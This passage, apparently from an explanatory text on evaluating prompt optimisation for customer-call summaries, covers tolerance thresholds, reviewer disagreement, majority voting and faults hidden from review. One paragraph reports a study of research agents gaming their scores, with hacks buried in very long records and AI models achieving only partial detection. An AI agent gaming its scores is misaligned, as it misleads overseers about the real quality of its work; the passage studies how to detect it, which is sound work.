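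The size of the tolerance matters. The Original prompt with an added line about promises scored 0.88. It is no better than the Original on any listed criterion and worse on brevity. Yet it is worth 0.91 to the follow-up team, compared with 0.90 for the Original, so it is an example of Brill's inferior region. A tolerance of 5 per cent below the top score would exclude this prompt, but 10 per cent would include it.

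If two summaries receive the same verdict on every criterion and a reviewer still prefers one, the criteria must have omitted something or the judge must have mis-measured something. If only their total scores are similar, the reviewer may weigh the listed criteria differently. Asking the reviewer for a reason helps to distinguish these cases.

*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) presents experimental evidence that people make better decisions when given a few different alternatives than when given a set of similar ones. The evidence concerns planning, so the size of any benefit for prompt optimisation is unknown. Comparing alternatives, whether by people or machines, also can't reveal a quality that all of them lack.

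### Disagreement and hidden faults

Reviewers disagree with one another, as METR's maintainers disagreed about a third of the human-written changes. A majority vote can make their verdicts more reliable. If each reviewer independently accepts an acceptable change 68 per cent of the time, a majority of three reviewers would accept it 76 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 81 per cent.

A majority vote is a poor way to find omissions. If each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that promises are missing, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will notice, but only a 22 per cent chance that two or more will. A team should therefore record every objection before deciding which ones matter. That decision can still go wrong, as it did when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

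Some faults are hard to find because the evidence is too long to read. Li and colleagues assembled 169 records of research agents gaming their scores. They made most of these by inserting hacks into honest records. The median record had more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one was part of the hack. They asked eight AI models to identify the commands that were part of each hack. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. A model can therefore narrow down what a person has to read, but it will miss some hacks.

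Other faults don't appear in the output. A summary can look complete to someone who hasn't heard the call, so the reviewer needs the recording too. The recording won't show whether the kettle arrived on Friday or whether the customer had to ring again, so the team also has to follow some cases after the call.
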